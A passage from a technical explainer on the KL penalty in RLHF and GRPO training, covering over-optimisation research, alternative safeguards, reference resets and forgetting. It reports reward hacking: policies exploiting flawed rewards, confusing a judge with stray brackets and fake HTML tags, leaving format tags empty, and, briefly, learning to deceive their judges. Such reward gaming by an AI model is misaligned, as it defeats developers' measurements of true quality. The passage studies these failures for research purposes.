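*What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses k3 in the loss, and that the penalty then barely restrains the policy. The advice to move the penalty into the reward is sound, but the guide overstates how weak the penalty is in the loss. Tang and Munos found almost no difference at low divergence. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss stabilised training on replies from an outdated policy, where runs without a penalty became unstable.

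Developers who want to keep the penalty in the loss can use k2, or a combination that *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. Both are correct only when the replies come from the current policy, so they too become biased after the first gradient step on a batch, or in systems that generate and train at the same time.

### Simpler algorithms

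Much of PPO's complexity comes from the value network and from reusing each batch. Later algorithms drop one or both.

Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from 1992, with a baseline. For each token, the loss is

−log π(y_t) · (R − V_t)

where R is the score of the whole reply and V_t is the value network's prediction. There is no probability ratio and no clipping. The KL term, with a beta of 0.05, goes into the loss. This saves code and settings but no memory, because Lee and colleagues still trained a value network as the baseline. The cost is that the method has no built-in correction for reusing old replies.

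The baseline can also be computed without a network. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several replies to the same prompt and subtracts the average of the other scores from each score. If four replies score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1 and the others each have −0.33.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also compares replies to one prompt, but keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. Its advantage is

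A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For the same four scores, the advantages are 1.73 for one reply and −0.58 for each of the other three. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so training on a correct solution also reinforces any mistaken steps in it.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Ratio and clipping | Usual place of the KL penalty | What it saves compared with PPO |
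|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value network | Yes | Reward | – |
| REINFORCE, as in Lee and colleagues | Value network | No | Loss | Ratio and clipping |
| RLOO | Other replies to the prompt | No | Reward | Value network, ratio and clipping |
| GRPO | Mean of the group | Yes | Loss | Value network |

Dropping the value network saves memory and compute, since it is typically as large as the policy and also needs training. With a programmed check as the reward, GRPO needs only the policy and the reference model in memory. It also avoids a difficult prediction problem. Shen and colleagues point out that value networks become unstable when the reward is a single pass or fail at the end of a long solution. However, the policy has to generate more replies per prompt, and it learns nothing from a group in which all replies pass or all fail.

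Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts with lopsided results. If one reply in 16 passes, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for each passing reply when half of them pass. The Dr. GRPO variant leaves out the division, which removes this distortion but also reduces the weight of hard problems that the model has just begun to solve.

Training results also depend on how the software averages the loss. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each reply first, so a token in a 100-token reply counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token reply. Other versions weight all tokens equally. *What Broke & Why* warns that the same recipe gives different results in three popular libraries because they average the loss differently by default.

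Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, call PPO's treatment of the KL penalty ad hoc and propose a method that learns the value of each possible token under the penalised objective. On summarisation and dialogue, their method optimised that objective about as well as PPO, and judge models chose its replies more often than PPO's.

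## Does the KL penalty stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward?

Training a model against a flawed reward for long enough can make its replies worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge the true quality of the replies at many points in training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model instead. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the truth, or gold reward, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies because each stands in for the gold reward. The proxies had between 3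 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with the KL penalty switched off in all but one set of runs.

As the policy drifted from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. Larger proxies and more data both gave higher peaks, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size was barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a lot, but going over the same ones four times didn't help.

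A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward. Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which policies learned to deceive their judges, are closer to that case.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues measured drift by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

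R = d · (α − β′ · log d)

Here β′ is a property of the proxy, separate from the penalty coefficient beta. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward climbs, and it was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes. β′ sets how soon the gold reward starts to fall, and it was smaller for larger proxies.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β′ − 1). The gain falls back to zero when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The table uses invented values, with α = 1.

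| β′ | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

The peak is very sensitive to β′, so a developer who could estimate β′ only to within a quarter would have little idea where to stop.

The formula is a fit to data, and it can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep climb. The team also fitted the formula R = d · (α − β′ · d) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

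Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a divergence of only 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence for the same gain. Some of its drift has no effect on the reward, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to another.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward would still rise.

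The same rise and fall occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model and trains the policy on preference labels in one step. DPO writes the reward in terms of the ideal policy, as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, and uses this expression as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss. The constant cancels because both replies answer the same prompt.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of beta. As they allowed more drift, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own rose and then fell. Runs that allowed a lot of drift often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results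 well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

In these DPO experiments the smallest model over-optimised the most, whereas policy size made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy also gives a poor reward.

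### A penalty that worked like early stopping

In the remaining set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. For a given amount of drift in the policy, measured by KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with a strong penalty, a weak one or none. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like ending training early.

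The penalty did raise the proxy's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and the gold reward. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL divergence. But the objective doesn't include the gold reward, so optimising proxy reward more efficiently may exploit more of the proxy's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues add that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's clipping already slows the drift from the starting policy. To them, clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they didn't know why.

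A KL penalty that works only like early stopping still has some use when nobody is measuring true quality, because it can stop the model from drifting further. But the developer has to pick the right beta in advance. A developer who can check the replies with a better judge during training can look for the point where true quality peaks.

### When the reward has a heavy tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as V + X, where V is a reply's true value and X is the error. In this model, whether the KL penalty stops exploitation depends on how often the reference model's replies have very large errors. The error has a light tail if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks exponentially or faster as x grows, like e^(−x), and a heavy tail if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, like 1/x³.

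If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the ideal policy's replies grows without bound as the penalty weakens toward zero (beta approaches 0).

The KL penalty can fail completely when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. For any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence from the reference model, however small, some policy achieves that reward without exceeding that divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference model.

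For example, suppose the policy copies the reference model except that, with probability 10/t, it gives a reply whose error is greater than t. For any t, this adds about 10 or more to the average reward.

| t | Share of replies with such an error | KL if the reference model's chance is 1/t³ | KL if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

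With the exponential tail, the extra reward requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats in every row. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls almost to zero as the errors get rarer and more extreme. In the last row, the average reward has risen by 10, although only about one reply in 100,000 differs from the reference model's.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. PPO learns only from replies that the policy samples, and in the last row the reference model would produce that reply once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed beta, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. They argue that once the reward is large, making the rare errors more extreme raises it more than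 keeping the other replies good does.

Rewards with a fixed maximum, such as a judge's score from 1 to 10 or a pass-or-fail check, rule out the catastrophic case but not ordinary exploitation. Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges gave scores of at most 9, yet every policy learned to exploit them, and a larger judge only delayed this.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random strings were light-tailed.

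The team also used an automatic search to find strings with unusually high scores. Outputting the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. More powerful searches might find strings that exploit the reward more, but the team found no sign of a heavy tail in the reward distribution.

With light-tailed errors, Gao and colleagues' policies should have kept improving, but they didn't. Kwa and colleagues think the assumption of independence fails because the replies with the largest errors also tend to be bad, like the reply with the invented closing time in the museum example. Another possibility they mention is that OpenAI's reward models did have heavy-tailed errors.

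In one of their examples, the guarantee fails even though the reward is right on average at every level of quality and its errors have light tails. True values follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exactly right for replies with values above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre replies in between, it has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Among replies that score above 6, mediocre ones outnumber those with values above 1 by about a million to one. At any higher threshold, nearly all the replies that pass still have a true value below 1.

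### How much drift can the data support?

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be safe to optimise for longer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much longer. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across replies and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

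The bound is the smaller of two limits. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, moving K nats from a starting policy that is independent of them can raise their average by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the amount of data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different replies and, in this model, provide no information about the rest. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so even perfect knowledge of those 2M replies could raise the average reward by only about σ√(2 log(2M)).

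The useful KL budget therefore grows with log M, and drift beyond it adds risk without raising the possible gain. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, so a thousand times as much data supports roughly twice the drift and about 41% more gain.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 replies from a fixed model. They used each proxy to select the best of N replies for many values of N, calculated the average gold reward at each N, and recorded the highest average.

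For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. With noisy labels, about a third of them reversed, the √(log M) line fit slightly less well but still explained at least 94.7%. The results were similar when the team reweighted the replies by e^(r/β), which approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

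The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish quickly. The evidence for the exact law is weaker, because plain log M fitted almost as well (99.0% for the smallest proxy). The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the drift at which it occurs, so the advice about the budget rests mainly on the theory. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about other replies, but a real reward model generalises from one reply to similar ones.

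A developer also can't simply set PPO's KL target to log M nats, because Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same improvement. The rule is more useful for judging how much extra drift additional labels justify, and ten times as many labels justify only slightly more.

### Limiting the damage or repairing the reward?

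Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object to the penalty on principle in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that it limits the harm a wrong reward can do by keeping the policy close to the reference model, but doesn't correct the reward's errors, so the policy is still trained to maximise a wrong reward. They call the penalty "a last-resort hedge" and would rather correct the reward.

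A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's replies to some prompt exploit a flaw in the reward. A policy that stays within 0.1 nats of the reference model can raise that share to about 8%. Within 1 nat the share can reach 36%, and at 4.6 nats every reply can exploit the flaw. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the gold reward under PPO peaked at 27 nats. A policy that far from the reference model could exploit a flaw in every reply, even if only one in 500 billion of the reference model's replies did so.

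The same paper also contains a good argument for the penalty. For any positive number λ, the average size of the reward's error on the policy's replies is at most

(KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[e^(λ · error)]) / λ

where E_ref is an average over the reference model's replies and the error counts as positive in either direction. The second term doesn't change during training. If the reward is accurate on the reference model's replies, it therefore has to remain fairly accurate on the replies of any policy close by. With a heavy-tailed error the second term is infinite and the bound is empty, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' result.

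The KL penalty is practical because it needs no new labels or second reward model, only a copy of the starting model and one extra pass over each reply. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that whether the penalty helps depends on the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of reward and searched for the best strength of each safeguard. The figures for the reward model are the share of replies that GPT-4.1 nano preferred to reference answers. The other figures are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

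| Reward | Policy size | Before | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Judge model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Programmed check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
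| Programmed check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The penalty made the largest difference with the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. Without a safeguard, policies learned to confuse the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The larger policy solved more than a third of the problems before training, almost none after training without a safeguard, and over half after training with the penalty. When a program checked the answers, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty either made no difference or held the policy back.

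The reward-model results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty is only a form of early stopping. The team stopped those runs early in every condition, based on the win rate during training, and the penalty still helped. It may have helped because they took a single gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect and the explicit penalty mattered more than in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs. The result is also consistent with Gao and colleagues' warning about hyperparameters.

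Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that none of the four penalty weights they tested prevented exploitation. They trained for up to 1,200 steps, which gives a policy a long time to find a flaw. They also used GRPO with the penalty in the loss, where it can restrain the policy less than a penalty of the same weight in the reward. The type of flaw probably matters too, since the penalty deters stray brackets far better than fluent text that the judge scores highly.

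### Steering away from sharp peaks

The last column of the table shows the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose as a replacement for the KL penalty. Gradient regularisation changes the objective to

expected reward − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength. The gradient is large where a small change to the policy would change the reward a lot. The method rests on the assumption that similar replies usually have similar true quality. If an extra bracket sends the score up sharply, the score is probably wrong. Penalising large gradients pushes training towards regions where the reward varies gently, without tying the policy to its starting point.

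In the judge experiments, the gradient grew just as exploitation began. In a separate run on summaries, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current replies as the gradient shrank. The mathematical argument is less convincing because it assumes a policy that chooses points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, which isn't how a language model chooses words.

The extra computation is small. In one set-up, each policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the replies took 7.4 seconds. The method also needs no reference model.

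Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all seven rows of the table. Its advantage was greatest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, resetting the reference model during training did slightly better.

The method works by avoiding sharp peaks in the reward, so its main weakness is errors that cover a wide, flat region, such as a reward model's preference for longer replies of every kind. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flat errors could even attract the policy, though they saw no sign of this. Their largest policy had 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the method performs on models of the size that companies deploy.

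### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. The policy receives their average score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The ensemble reduces the error when only one model overrates a reply, but not when all the models learned the same mistake from the same kind of data.

Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, but ensembles did badly in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger reward model that played no part in training supplied the gold reward. The proxy agreed with the gold reward on 85.7% of pairs. No run used a KL penalty, and the results are averages over five runs.

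| Method | Highest gold reward | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, minus disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Both ensembles peaked below plain PPO. The method that optimizes for the worst plausible reward did even worse, apparently because it was too conservative to benefit from the accurate parts of the proxy reward.

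The last row is Wang and colleagues' own proposal, which minimises the worst-case regret over all rewards within a certain distance of the proxy. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for a given reward. In practice, the method adds a small bonus to replies that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The bonus grows with the KL divergence from the reference model, so Wang and colleagues still use KL to judge how far to trust the reward, even though they criticise the KL penalty.

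One benchmark with a very small policy isn't enough to rank the methods, particularly as Wang and colleagues chose their own method's settings by a grid search. The results do show that a safeguard can do more harm than good. We can't tell from them whether any of these methods beats a well-chosen KL penalty, because the benchmark didn't include one.

### Retraining on fresh replies

The most direct repair is to collect labels on the policy's latest replies and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues derived what this should achieve but didn't test it. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula becomes

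R = d · (α − β′ · log d + β′ · log k)

With α = 1 and β′ = 0.4, the gain from a single run peaks at a KL divergence of 20 nats and falls to 0.8 by 100 nats. Four stages over the same distance would give a gain of 6.3, because each stage stops before its own peak.

Real gains would probably be smaller. The derivation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short. Retraining also does not remove the part of the error that α captures, such as random noise in the scores.

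The usual objection to retraining the reward model is cost. Automatic feedback weakens that objection, since Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one. But fresh labels from a judge model only make the reward model agree with the judge again, and each new reward model will relearn the judge's errors. Gao and colleagues' experiments didn't have this problem because their gold model was correct by definition.

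## When is the reference model moved or left out?

Developers can update the reward as the policy changes by collecting fresh labels. They can also change the reference model, the other part of the objective that is otherwise fixed. Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models have trained without a reference model, and others periodically replace it with a newer copy of the policy.

### The cost of a fixed reference

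A reference model takes up memory and must process every reply. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a science and mathematics model, reports dropping the KL penalty because the policy and the reference model didn't fit together on the project's two H100 processors.

A fixed reference also limits how far the policy can usefully move. With a reward between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.01, the best policy stays within 100 nats of the reference model, because beyond that the penalty outweighs any possible gain. Over a 10,000-token solution, that limit averages 0.01 nats per token.

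The KL penalty is most restrictive for replies that the starting model rarely gave. Suppose only one in a million of that model's replies solves a problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. With a beta of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but still gives it only 2% of the time. With a beta of 0.05, it gives the solution more than 99% of the time. In practice, the policy has to sample the solution before training can reinforce it, and removing the penalty doesn't help with that.

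### Reasoning models trained without a penalty

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. They used PPO with no KL term and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They took one gradient step per batch, so PPO's clipping hardly restrained the policy either. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A DeepSeek model built on the same pretrained model had scored 47.0% after about ten times as many training steps.

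Hu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the reward, with one in the loss, and without one. The version without a KL term had the highest average score on three benchmarks, and its replies lengthened the most. They plot this result but give no figures for the gap. Their other reasons for leaving out the KL term are that it slows training, uses computation and adds a setting to tune.

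*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reached 50% on AIME 2024 from the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, in half as many steps as DeepSeek. It argues that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so holding it close is unnecessary. It doesn't measure the effect of removing the KL term, which isn't among the changes it lists as raising its score from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%.

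The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that in the second stage of training, a KL term in the loss pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference model was close to zero. According to a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's AIME score then levelled off, and the developers dropped the term. But the survey also says that Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept a KL term and their models still improved substantially.

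Longer replies alone don't show that dropping the penalty worked. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) applied the same kind of training to translation. Without the penalty, replies eventually grew longer, but much of the gain in quality came before they did.

### Why a programmed check changes the case

A KL penalty protects against errors in the reward, and a good programmed check makes few of them. *DAPO* reduced these errors further by rewriting problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, which a program can compare without interpreting a formula. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their program couldn't assess them well.

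The argument about distance is less simple than *DAPO* suggests. If the reference model passes a check 10% of the time, discarding its failures produces a KL divergence of only log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, and even at a pass rate of one in a million the divergence is only 13.8 nats. In principle, a policy could become accurate while staying close to the reference model. But a network can't simply filter its replies, so it has to learn habits, such as checking a step or trying a different method, and these change the probabilities of thousands of tokens.

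Policies can also exploit programmed checks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to write its observations between tags before answering. Some replies left the tags empty and still earned the format reward. When the researchers added a reward for length, some replies repeated the empty tags.

Even with an accurate reward, a model can improve unevenly across problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a programmed reward and no KL penalty. On the kinds of problem that were hardest for the model before training, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest kinds, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9% over the same steps.

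Some projects with programmed rewards have needed the KL penalty to keep training stable. In the visual-spatial experiments, training collapsed easily without it, and a beta of only 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty this weak can barely limit what a policy learns, and it probably matters only once the text has become extremely improbable under the reference model. *SpatialThinker* (2025), also on spatial reasoning from images, reports its best results with a beta of 0.01 and noticeably worse results without the penalty, particularly on 3D tasks.

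The KL penalty matters more when training has no outside check. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a model's own confidence as the reward and describes the penalty as critical.

### Moving the reference

With reference resets, the trainer periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The penalty then starts again from zero, so the policy can change further in each round.

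If every round reaches its optimum, the result is easy to calculate. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π_ref · e^(r/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". The second round starts from π₁, so

π₂ ∝ π₁ · e^(r/β) ∝ π_ref · e^(2r/β)

After k rounds the exponent is kr/β, which equals r/(β/k), so k rounds with a coefficient of β have the same optimum as one round with β/k. In theory, resets are therefore only a slow way to weaken the penalty. In the museum example, two rounds with a β of 1 give the invented closing time a probability of 89%, as does one round with a β of 0.5.

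Ackermann and colleagues found that reference resets did better than that. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the gold reward, and reset the reference every 200 gradient steps. The figures are the share of summaries that the gold model scored above the dataset's own summaries.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
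| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed beta worked as well as resetting the reference model. The team also compared a run with resets and a beta of 0.3 with a run without resets and a beta of 0.06, which are equivalent after five rounds according to the formula. By step 1,200, the reward model used in training scored the two runs about equally, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Lowering beta in steps while keeping the original reference model also helped, but less than resets did.

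The proposed explanation is the same as for gradient regularisation: resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate. In each round, the reward rose quickly and levelled off before the gradient shrank. The next round therefore began where the reward was more accurate, and the new reference model held the policy near that region. The DPO results fit this explanation without proving it, since DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and resets brought it no consistent gain.

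The team put the KL term in the loss, where the usual estimate has a different optimum, so the equivalence with beta/k probably doesn't hold exactly for these runs. The advantage of resets also didn't carry over to the team's comparison of safeguards on general instructions, where resets beat a fixed reference by half a percentage point for the smallest Qwen2.5 model but fell 3.6 points behind for the largest. Resets also need many more gradient steps.

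The reference can move much more often than every 200 steps. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains small models from scratch, so it has no starting model worth staying close to. Its GRPO baseline instead penalises divergence from the policy that generated the current batch. On tasks where the only reward came at the end, GRPO's error increased during training without this penalty. The penalty stabilises each update but, like clipping, doesn't limit the total change.

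### Earlier skills

When beta is 0, as Dymetman notes, the objective no longer contains the starting model, so nothing in it protects earlier skills.

Yet reinforcement learning seems to preserve earlier skills fairly well without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO and no KL term, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning to the same performance on the new task caused much more forgetting, probably because supervised examples can be very different from what the model would write, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of replies it already gives.

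They also used a small image network to test whether distance itself causes the forgetting. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then only on telling even digits from odd ones. Its KL divergence from the starting network explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In the language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. When they chose training labels that solved the digit task with the least possible divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation alone, but it comes from a three-layer network. They also measured KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the usual penalty, so the usual penalty controls this measure only indirectly.

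Results from larger projects differ on whether dropping the penalty harms a model's general abilities. Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, trained with no penalty, scored 84.9% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, up from 83.3% for the pretrained model. In *APO* (2025), on models that handle images and text, dropping the penalty gave better reasoning scores at most points in training but consistently worse scores on general benchmarks. A developer who drops the penalty therefore has to test other skills during training.

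### Variety in replies

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that with common settings the penalised objective itself causes the loss of variety, although the penalty is known for preserving variety because it rewards entropy. With a beta of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 makes one reply e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as another that was equally likely at the start. Equal rewards don't restore variety, because replies with the same reward keep their original ratio at any beta. If the starting model used one correct method 100 times as often as another, the ideal policy does too.

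To fix this, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but rare replies. Two replies are equally likely under the ideal policy when r + β · log π_ref is the same for both. With β = 0.1, the rarer method in the example needs an extra reward of 0.1 × log 100 ≈ 0.46. They report that this increased variety without lowering quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

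*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward causes mode collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. Its solution is to divide the reward for each outcome by the probability of that outcome. The penalty then serves only to keep the policy near the reference model.

A theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* appears to contradict both papers. Under the theorem, every reply keeps some probability when there is a KL penalty, and the paper concludes that the policy can't collapse. But that probability could be as low as one in a billion, in which case users would almost never see the reply.

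Another proposal is to change the direction of the KL divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that training on verifiable rewards often raises accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. It argues that the standard KL direction fails to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction alone does not solve the problem, because the reversed penalty has its own target distribution, which may be just as narrow.

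An objective with no KL penalty does not reward variety, so none of this is a reason to drop the penalty. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in early runs, and addresses this by raising the upper clipping limit on a token's probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 while leaving the lower limit at 0.8. A rare token whose probability grows at the upper limit in every batch then becomes 100 times as likely after 19 batches instead of 26.

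### What developers do now, and when it makes sense

Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty in 2025 for tasks with programmed rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, acting as an agent and general use. According to BestHub's *Inside GLM-5*, the reasoning stage has no KL term, so that training converges faster. To prevent forgetting, the developers use distillation between stages, which trains the model to match the outputs of a teacher model. The teachers are presumably earlier versions of the model, which would then play part of the reference model's role.

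Leaving out the reference model is reasonable when a reliable program checks the answers and the developer monitors other skills and the variety of replies. If such training becomes unstable, a very small beta is worth trying before a more complicated fix. When the reward comes from a reward model, a classifier or a judge, the policy has more errors to exploit, so the developer needs either the penalty or another safeguard that has worked on a similar reward. Resetting the reference model is reasonable when a run has stalled and the reward is fairly accurate, as long as someone checks true quality after each round. With enough resets, the policy can drift as far as it could with no penalty.

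## Does automatic feedback train models as good as those trained on human feedback?

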